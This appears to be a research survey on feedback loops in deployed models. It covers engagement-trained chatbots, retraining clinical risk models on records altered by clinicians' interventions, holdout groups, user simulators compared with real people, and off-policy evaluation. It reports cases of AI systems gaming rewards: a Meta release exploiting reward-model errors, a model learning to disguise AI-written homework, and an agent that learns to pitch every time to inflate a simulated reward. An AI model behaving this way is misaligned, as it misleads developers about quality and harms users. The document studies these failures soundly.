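That model had looked reliable in validation. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts. The correlation therefore supports using the score to compare ordinary releases, but not using it as a training target.

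Companion apps have pursued engagement more directly. In 2023, researchers at the app Chai reported training a model to predict which replies would keep users talking, and discarding replies with low scores. In A/B tests, this made the average conversation up to 70% longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a longer series of updates to a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions after the public launch in July 2024 and compared each with its predecessor for a week. Seven of them increased both how regularly people used the product (breadth) and how much active users used it (depth).

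Version 12 was the exception. Before release, Meta's reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. In live use, however, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. In a second offline test, which used conversations from internal testers, version 12 had won only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now treat a large gap between the two tests, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

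The rule is sensible, but the three successful releases that followed are weak evidence for it. If every release had a 7 in 8 chance of success regardless of the rule, three successes in a row would happen 67% of the time.

Meta's approach was also more cautious than Cursor's in one respect. Nie and colleagues found users' behavior too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they used trained annotators' preferences instead. They used predictions of only two user signals, a thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, and only to select training examples. But the goal was still engagement, and a one-week test of engagement cannot show whether people value the companion or are using it out of a habit they would rather break.

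### Training on stored conversations

Much of the published research on learning from real conversations uses fixed logs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) and trained a small Llama model on conversations from WildChat. They found that in 26.5% of user messages, the user tried an earlier request again and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% of messages expressed praise. In one version of RLHI, the model uses the user's next message to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer, and training then favors the rewrite over the original. In a study, ten participants preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72.6% of comparisons.

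The gain depended heavily on filtering. The win rate in an automated evaluation rose by 23.4 points when a reward model removed poor examples, and by 2.5 points without it. A company that trained on everything its users wrote would benefit much less. Filtering, however, would make the filter's errors part of the reward signal.

The logs also came from a different model, ChatGPT. To avoid training on its answers, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit them, so the users' complaints were attached to answers they had never seen. This may be enough to learn what people generally dislike, but it cannot show how people would respond to the retrained model. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know a model learns from it, and they leave a live feedback loop to future work.

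The same limitation applies to the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which also learned from logs of other models. They did test continuous updates, but only with simulated users. When a simulated user's preference switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, the model soon followed. A system that adapts this quickly could also learn bad behavior quickly, and the researchers warn that the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

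*Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes a partial safeguard. The method splits each user reply into corrections that any good answer must satisfy, preferences that apply only in some situations, and content the model shouldn't learn from. If a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests an unrelated poem, only the correction changes the model's default behavior. The training data again came from logs, so the experiments don't show whether the sorting would remain accurate as users adapted.

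A developer can also create a feedback loop without collecting any ratings. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that people are more likely to publish a model's output when it is correct, and that later models train on what people publish. In its experiments, models improved at planning over several generations of this selection. People's choices act as a reward that nobody has written down, so it is hard to control and could conflict with safety training.

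### Personal agents

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can use email, files and financial services. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes how OpenClaw adapts through saved files, which contain its memories, behavioral settings and skills. The agent updates these files itself and loads them at every session, so the company that validated the underlying model has never tested the agent that an owner ends up with.

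*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates the model's weights from the user's replies, with a training step after every 16 samples. The system serves the model, runs the user's environment, judges the replies and trains at the same time, and none of these four processes is a regression test. When three users shared a model, it took an average of 10.3 sessions to learn what each user wanted.

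Those users were simulated, and their preferences were easy to check. One teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, which a model can satisfy by padding. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, and the model learned in under 12 sessions to provide them. Such feedback reflects only the wishes of the person giving it, so a teacher who receives the disguised homework has no influence on what the model learns from the student.

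Kongsilp simulated such learning for longer, in 127 runs of up to a year. In a shopping test, the users knew whether they had received the right product but were often polite about failures. One version of the judge counted polite replies as successes, and three of its five models collapsed after the first night's training. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. The accepted examples remained accurate but were scarce, and by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work, a decline that Meta's one-week tests would have been far too short to detect.

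## Hospital records after clinicians act on predictions

Deaths, infections and emergency admissions are harder to inflate than clicks or heart reactions. But when clinicians prevent harm by acting on a model's warning, the record contains a flagged patient who stayed well, just as it would after a false alarm.

### How a prevented harm becomes a false alarm

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is 40%. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80% (40 of 50). Clinicians then treat a random selection of the flagged patients, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the harm.

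| Flagged patients treated | Harms prevented | Harms recorded among the 100 | Measured precision | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| 40 | 12 | 28 | 28% | 74% |
| 80 | 24 | 16 | 16% | 62% |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 10% | 50% |

Each patient's score is the same in all four rows. The model's measured performance falls only because the treatment works, and it is lowest when patients do best.

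Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. Suppose the flagged patients all have low blood pressure and a fast pulse, and clinicians treated 80 of them. In the new records, 16% of such patients deteriorate, so a retrained model predicts a 16% risk. That is correct for patients whose clinicians have received an alert, but clinicians will read it as the risk if they do nothing extra. If the hospital sends alerts only above 20%, the new version stops flagging these patients, nobody treats them early, and 40 of the next 100 deteriorate. A third version trained on those outcomes would flag them again. Perdomo and colleagues' model alternates between two predictions in the same way, but here patients come to harm in every second round.

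Standard advice on maintaining these models doesn't account for this. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends, among other measures, software that monitors a model's accuracy and triggers an update when it falls. In the example, this software would trigger an update because the alerts were working.

### Correcting the measured accuracy

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured how large the distortion could become for a published hospital model, which they left unchanged. For each flagged patient who had received no intervention, they used a chosen probability, the intervention frequency, to decide whether to mark the patient as treated. If a patient they marked as treated had suffered the adverse outcome, they erased that outcome with a second chosen probability, the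 intervention's effectiveness.

They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. It fell below 0.5 because most of the remaining harms were among patients with low scores. A hospital that saw such a low AUROC might well switch off a model that was helping to prevent nearly every harm it predicted.

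Their proposed correction estimates how many outcomes the alerts prevented and adds them back. Let CE be the model's causal effect on the overall rate of harm, which is negative if the model helps. Then

true precision = measured precision − CE / (share of patients flagged).

To estimate CE, the hospital multiplies the average effect of treatment on treated patients by the share of patients treated, then subtracts the same product for the period before deployment. In the example with 80 treated patients, treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 30 percentage points on average. The hospital treats 8% of all patients and treated none before deployment, so CE is −0.30 × 0.08 = −0.024. The corrected precision is 0.16 + 0.024/0.1 = 40%, and a similar formula restores the sensitivity to 80%.

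The effect of treatment is hard to estimate because clinicians tend to treat sicker patients. These patients do worse on average, so a simple comparison makes the treatment look less effective than it is. If the hospital estimated the effect at 15 points instead of 30, the corrected precision would be only 28%.

Ansari and colleagues tested the correction on a million simulated patients. Its estimates closely matched the true values in four scenarios, including one where something else introduced after the model also prompted treatment. However, the simulated clinicians did not use information that only they could see. Real clinicians notice how ill a patient looks, and if the records omit such observations, the estimated treatment effect can be wrong. The method is also limited to models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, which excludes systems that recalculate a patient's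 risk every few minutes.

### Retraining on altered records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They described the work in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) and published the final version as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023).

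In the main experiment, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten consecutive periods, trained a model to predict death in one period and simulated its use in the next. They changed the record from death to survival for a chosen share of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. After each update they reset the alert threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths, so any loss of quality appeared as false alarms.

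Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so it falls as false alarms rise. After one retraining, specificity was 0.27 when clinicians prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, compared with 0.44 when the model had no effect on care. Among 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no effect on care, 0.48 when clinicians prevented 5% of predicted deaths and 0.41 when they prevented 50%.

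The first 5% did more damage than the next 45%. A likely reason is that the simulation also included neglect. It assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classed as safe die because staff pay them less attention. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die. A model with 90% sensitivity and 44% specificity correctly flags 90 of them, and preventing 5% of those deaths removes four or five from the records. The model also correctly clears 396 survivors, and neglect adds about four deaths among them. The model must now catch some deaths among patients who looked safe, so it has to flag many more people. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also did damage without neglect, but their 5% figures include it, and a hospital that avoided neglect would probably see less damage.

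A model can also affect the training data of a model built later. In another experiment, a hospital used a model that predicted acute kidney injury and later built one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When clinicians acted successfully on half of the relevant correct predictions, 185 of those deaths became survivals, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. When two models ran at the same time, acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and could make the other's outdated.

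Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model data on which patients had received an intervention because of a prediction, and also tried dropping those patients from the training data. Neither remedy fully restored performance. In the earlier example, dropping the 80 treated patients leaves 20, of whom 8 deteriorate. This gives the correct risk of 40%, but only because clinicians chose whom to treat at random. If they had treated the sickest patients first, the remaining 20 would have been healthier than the original 100. Both remedies also require a record of who acted on which prediction. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking the patients whom predictions affect.

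### Good scores that hide harm

A model's accuracy can also hold steady or improve while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give fewer patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, then treats only patients with good predicted survival, meaning those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients it would help.

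Suppose that half of the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. When everyone received radiotherapy, the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumors don't receive it because the model predicts poor survival for them. More of them die as a result, which widens the survival gap between the two groups from 20 points to 40 and raises the AUROC to 0.71.

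What a change in AUROC means therefore depends on how clinicians treated patients before they used the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a simple case with one yes-or-no patient feature, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the hospital goes from treating no one to treating only high-risk patients, the policy helped if AUROC falls and did harm if it rises. In the radiotherapy example, where the hospital stops treating patients with poor prospects, a rise also means harm. This rule may not hold for real models with many inputs, and they do not recommend using it to evaluate new models.

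They also examine calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. They prove that in this setting a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

A calibration check would reveal a problem at the cancer center, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors but only 20% now survive. If the center responded by retraining the model, the new model would predict 20% survival and the center would keep withholding radiotherapy. Later checks would then show good calibration even though the policy was still harming patients. To detect the harm, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and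 compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### A case where retraining helped

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from regular retraining. Their model predicted hospital admission from information that nurses collect when patients arrive at an emergency department in Perth, Australia. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

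Without retraining, the model's daily estimate of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 beds. Retraining on all earlier visits reduced the error to 4.0 beds when done every six months and 4.5 when done every three, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two schedules. Monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the problem, since it was 0.860 in the original data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years without retraining. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so it can stay high while the model predicts too many or too few admissions in total.

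Retraining was safe here because the researchers ran the model only on past records. Staff never saw its predictions, so the changes in the data came from the population, hospital practice and the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if staff used the predictions, retraining might be less risky than for a model that prompts preventive treatment, because preparing a bed doesn't stop a patient from needing it. Staff might admit borderline patients more readily when a bed is waiting, but that would probably affect the data much less than preventive treatment would.

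### Scotland's emergency-admission score

SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. According to Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, Public Health Scotland calculates the score monthly for about 80% of residents. Family doctors can look it up and offer high-risk patients extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012, and its formula stayed the same for over a decade.

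Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 of the tool on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Doctors could see version 3 scores throughout that period. If a condition led to a high score and doctors responded with effective care, the condition would look less dangerous in the new training data. Version 4 might then underestimate the risk, and doctors might withdraw the care that had kept it low. The researchers can't measure the size of this effect because Scotland has no comparable recent records from doctors without access to the score.

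The same problem affects their comparison of the two versions. The 50,000 people whom version 4 ranked highest included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the 50,000 whom version 3 ranked highest. But doctors may have prevented some admissions in that second group, and the comparison counts each prevented admission as an error by version 3. Some of version 4's advantage may therefore come from having learned where version 3 had already helped.

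Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. Suppose version 3 gives a patient a 40% risk, extra care lowers the actual risk to 25%, and version 4 learns to predict 25%. The doctor would still see 40% and have a reason to continue the care. This makes the scores slightly less accurate. The method also keeps version 3's score when it is too high, so a patient whose risk has fallen because of a better drug would still have an outdated score.

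To test how soon such a score needs updating, the researchers also applied a model trained on data up to May 2014 to new patient data from the next three years, and its performance did not decline significantly. Public Health Scotland plans to recalculate version 4 scores every month without repeatedly retraining the model, which avoids further contamination for now.

### Holdout groups

A more general remedy is to randomly choose a holdout group of patients whose clinicians don't see the prediction but can still use their own judgment and any treatment. The developer trains the next version only on this group's records, which still reflect the risk under ordinary care. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because clinicians had reasons for not treating them.

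Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, compare using a holdout set with never updating the model and with retraining it on everyone's records. They assume that risks drift over time and that more accurate scores help patients more. With a well-chosen holdout size and update schedule, the total cost of inaccurate or missing scores then grows as *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N*, while under the other two strategies it grows at least in proportion to *N*. In a population eight times as large, the total cost would be about four times as high with holdout sets and at least eight times as high without them.

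If the group is too small, the next model will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, many people go without a useful score. With *n* people held out, the total cost is

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*),

where *k*₁ is the average cost for a person without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, using partly synthetic data, they estimate that the best size is about 10,300, or 2.6%. They give two slightly different values for *k*₁, which imply roughly 17 or 32 additional cases of pre-eclampsia among the women held out.

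Withholding alerts to measure a model's precision harms more patients when the predicted harm is more common and easier to prevent. In the example at the start of this section, measuring precision to within about 10 percentage points requires withholding alerts for about 100 patients whom the model would have flagged. Of these patients, 40 would deteriorate, compared with 16 if clinicians had seen the alerts and treated 80 of the patients, so the measurement would result in 24 preventable harms.

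*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), by Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, some of whom also helped develop SPARRA, considers three ways to choose the hold-out group. A simple random sample gives the most reliable data, but it works only if patients aren't asked for consent, since those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Randomly choosing whole hospitals or regions gives patients in the same place the same care, but makes that care depend on where they live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but produces an unrepresentative group, and a model trained on it may be less accurate for everyone else.

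Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout defensible for SPARRA, where the harm is rarely immediate and the score is a small part of a doctor's decision. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. They write that withholding its alerts, even with consent, would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics." But an inaccurate sepsis model is also more dangerous than an inaccurate SPARRA score. They acknowledge this conflict, and expect that the models for which a holdout would do the most harm are generally also the ones for which an inaccurate update would do the most harm.

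Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing a holdout can be unethical too, because it exposes the whole population to inaccurate scores instead of a small group. This argument is strongest when a model needs frequent updates, and SPARRA's three years of stable performance suggest that some models don't. It also assumes that developers can't adequately correct for interventions, but whether they can depends on how well hospitals record them.

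The ethical objection to withholding predictions from some doctors is weakest when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Researchers in Wales evaluated a model that predicts emergency admissions by giving family doctors access to it at different, randomly assigned times. The doctors still waiting served as a temporary holdout group, and none of them had to give up a tool they already used. Once every doctor has access, a staged rollout like this stops producing unaffected records for later updates to the model.

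## Experiments comparing simulated users with real people

A staged rollout takes months, but some companies have to judge a new version of an assistant every few weeks or hours. Many developers therefore first test each version on a user simulator, which costs little and can repeat the same tasks for every version.

A simulator can write the user's side of the conversation and also judge the result, for example by rating it. If it is too helpful, the system's task is easier than it would be with people, and if it is too generous, it overrates the outcome. Several teams have measured both errors by giving people and simulators the same tasks.

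### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. Each of its 165 tasks gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and a program checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people in the United States play the customer instead, with three conversations per task, and ran 31 language models on the same tasks.

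The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so any difference in results came from the customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of 146 people with simulated users, lacked this control. The people talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI), on which 100 is a perfect match with people:

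USI = [*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

- *D*₁ covers communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- *D*₂ covers how much information the customer gives and how early.
- *D*₃ covers clarification, including questions and expressions of doubt.
- *D*₄ covers reactions associated with errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, after sorting the tasks into five levels of difficulty.
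- Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of a conversation match people's.

Each *D* averages several measurements. If a behavior has frequency *M* among simulated customers and *H* among real ones, its score is 200 × min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and real customers were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the score for politeness is 200 × 15.3/64.3, or about 48.

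Comparing separate groups of people with each other gave a USI of 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling for simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The average can also mislead a developer who needs a simulator for one purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a USI of only 60.3, but its calibration error of 0.081 was as low as the error between groups of people. It was therefore better for estimating success rates on these tasks than DeepSeek-V3.1, whose error was 0.119.

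### Easier customers and kinder ratings

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode." Simulated customers tended to give complete information at the start, and when something went wrong they often politely proposed an alternative instead of complaining. In the air-purifier task, the real customer answered in fragments and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three.

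Telling a simulated user to behave more realistically does not necessarily make it more like a real person. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, the simulator studied most closely, rated the agent's overall performance higher by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness higher by 55%. But it gave slightly lower ratings than people for task completion.

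τ-bench's automatic check was no substitute for people's judgment either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had failed. Some of those checks were probably wrong, since later audits found faults in the benchmark. In other cases the customer may have been wrong, like the customers in Kongsilp's simulation who thanked an assistant for work it hadn't done. Human ratings are the right standard for how a conversation felt, but not always for what happened in the database.

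### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied τ-bench's shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. When only the user simulator changed, the agent's success rate went from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, for people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They set each task's difficulty by the agent's success rate over five runs with a GPT-4o simulator, from 0% to 100%. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

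The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated success rate over all 18 tasks was 50% by design.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
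| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The dialect gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Despite an apparent conflict, the average results here agree with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators inflate success. The agent succeeded with 45.2% of American participants, about 5 percentage points below its rate with simulated users. The gap is smaller than in Zhou and colleagues' study, which used a different agent and many more simulators.

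Part of the underestimate on hard tasks probably also comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some tasks may therefore have landed in the hardest group by chance, and success on them would have risen above zero with new simulated users too. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite and ran it again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. Chance explains the overestimate on moderate tasks less well. The agent's average over all the shop tasks was about 68%, so new runs would more likely have raised the 60% than lowered it to 39%. Both figures are imprecise because each level had only three tasks.

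The average also depends on who takes part. For speakers of Standard American English it was almost exact, at 50.6% against 50%, although errors at individual difficulty levels averaged 11.7 points. AAVE speakers, who made up nearly half of the sample, accounted for the whole shortfall among Americans. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed number of points.

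Relying on simulated failures can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with real people. They attributed most of the failures with real people to the user, which suggests that some of the gap in both studies came from people misreading the goals they had been given.

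### Customers who can leave and users who believe what they say

Participants assigned a goal, such as returning an air purifier, cannot decide against it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, and a language model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

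The simulator was 0.40 steps too close to buying for customers who never paid, but only 0.09 steps too close for those who eventually did. When simulating the customers who never paid, it showed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for the real customers, and deliberation in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest removed most of the average error, but it then made buyers too reluctant and still failed to identify who would leave. A test with such a simulator would miss the kind of customer who disappears from a company's feedback data.

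Simulators can also react to different features of an answer than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, because it responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that another model judged false, the simulator objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In objecting, the simulator often contradicted the belief it was supposed to hold.

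This simulator would usually push back when an assistant flatters a user's false belief, but real people rarely would, so tests that use the simulator would make sycophancy look less rewarding than it is. By contrast, simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement about as strongly as people did, but pushed back too often overall.

### Choosing between versions

A developer deciding whether to release an update may only need to know which version is better. Simulated users are reasonably good at identifying the version people prefer in aggregate. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four models, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual preferences poorly.

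However, the people preferred models that the researchers had fine-tuned on human preferences, and those models were also more sycophantic and more likely to build a relationship with the user. A simulator that reproduces people's ranking will also rank these models higher.

A simulator that behaves more like real users also does not necessarily rank agents more accurately. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the User-Sim Index, compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which users had worked with agents on apps, designs and other products. The simulator that best matched real users' ranking of nine agents put 30 of the 36 possible pairs in the same order as real users did, a rank correlation of 0.67. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like the original users but got only 26 pairs right.

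The team also planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favoring one agent, to see which quality measures would detect them. The behavioral index from the τ-bench study detected none. Measures that compare how often people and simulators do certain things can miss whether the user approved the right work. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults. When the best of those measures let through 5% of conversations with faults in the user's goals, requirements or manner, it kept only 10% of the sound simulated ones.

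### Frozen systems

All these experiments compared simulated users with real people while the AI system stayed fixed. They tested how well simulated users could stand in for people in evaluating that system, but did not test a system that updates as it learns from users. In performative prediction, the distribution map gives the behavior that each possible model would produce. A simulator is an estimate of this map, and an experiment with one fixed model checks the estimate only for that model.

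A simulator that matches people today may no longer match them after the agent is updated. Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran five of their simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators' ranking by score stayed largely the same. But they compared the simulators with people who had used GPT-5.2, so the check doesn't show whether people would have behaved differently with Gemini. Short sessions also can't show whether customers become less careful, or stop asking for criticism, after months with an assistant.

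### When the simulator supplies the reward

Errors in a simulator's ratings do harm when they favor some answers over others, because training makes the favored answers more common. If a simulator rated every conversation one point too high, training on its ratings would do no harm, because every answer would gain equally.

In Chen's data, simulated customers deliberated 75% of the time after a sales pitch, and real ones 45%. Suppose an agent can also answer questions without pitching, which keeps 60% of both real and simulated customers deliberating, and its reward is the share who deliberate. An agent that pitches in a tenth of its conversations scores 61.5% in simulation and 58.5% with people, so the simulator overestimates the reward by 3 points. Training on the simulated reward teaches the agent to pitch every time. Its simulated score rises to 75% and its real score falls to 45%, so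 the same simulator now overestimates the reward by 30 points.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues tested the first half of this problem with real people. They trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulator. Separate language models judged the conversations, so the simulators supplied only the user's turns.

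Training an assistant with a standard role-playing simulator raised its score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people who worked with the original and trained assistants on writing tasks preferred the trained one in only 50.6% of comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. When the simulator was instead fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 58.1% of the time. If the role-playing simulator had also judged the conversations, as in Williams and colleagues' training loop, its rating errors would also have entered the reward.

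Testing an assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained with reveals only some of the problems that appear with real people. The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator, at 88.5 and 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator they scored 72.9 and 82.5, and people later noticed this difference too. But the assistant that scored 72.9 was still 12 points above the original assistant with that simulator, and people did not detect this improvement in the writing tasks.

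The benefit of fine-tuning on human messages may not extend to every task. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator trained on WildChat users, had a USI of only 62.0 on τ-bench. The agent succeeded less often with such specialized simulators than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions. A simulator that is useful for training on open-ended writing can apparently still be poor at imitating a customer with a detailed request.

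Developers are building user simulators specifically to train agents. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested agents trained this way with a panel of nine simulated users, and states that transfer to people remains untested. It also warns that simulators from different companies may share the same biases, and that a higher reward doesn't guarantee any benefit to users, particularly when the agent's task is to persuade them.

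## Forecasts from logged conversations, checked after release

A developer whose product already has users can use its logs to predict how a new version will behave, then check the prediction after release. The logs contain real requests, the current version's replies and often the users' reactions, so the developer doesn't have to simulate users.

### Reweighting an old version's results

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new version's results from an old version's logs. The main obstacle, which *Double Clipping* (2023) describes for recommenders, is that the logs contain reactions only to what the old version chose. The standard solution is inverse propensity scoring, which *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). It gives a logged reply more weight if the new version would choose it more often:

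V̂ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [π_new(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / π_old(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*.

Here *xᵢ* is the situation in conversation *i*, *aᵢ* the reply, *rᵢ* the user's reaction (1 for approval, 0 otherwise), and π the probability that a version gives that reply. The correction for covariate shift works the same way but reweights inputs instead of replies.

Suppose a system chooses between two replies. The old version shows reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%, while the new one would show A 40% and B 60%. Users approve of A half the time and of B 70% of the time. In 1,000 conversations logged from the old version, A gets 450 approvals, each weighted by 0.4/0.9, and B gets 70, each weighted by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The new version's estimated approval rate is (200 + 420)/1,000 = 0.62, which matches its true rate of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7. The old version's approval rate is 0.52.

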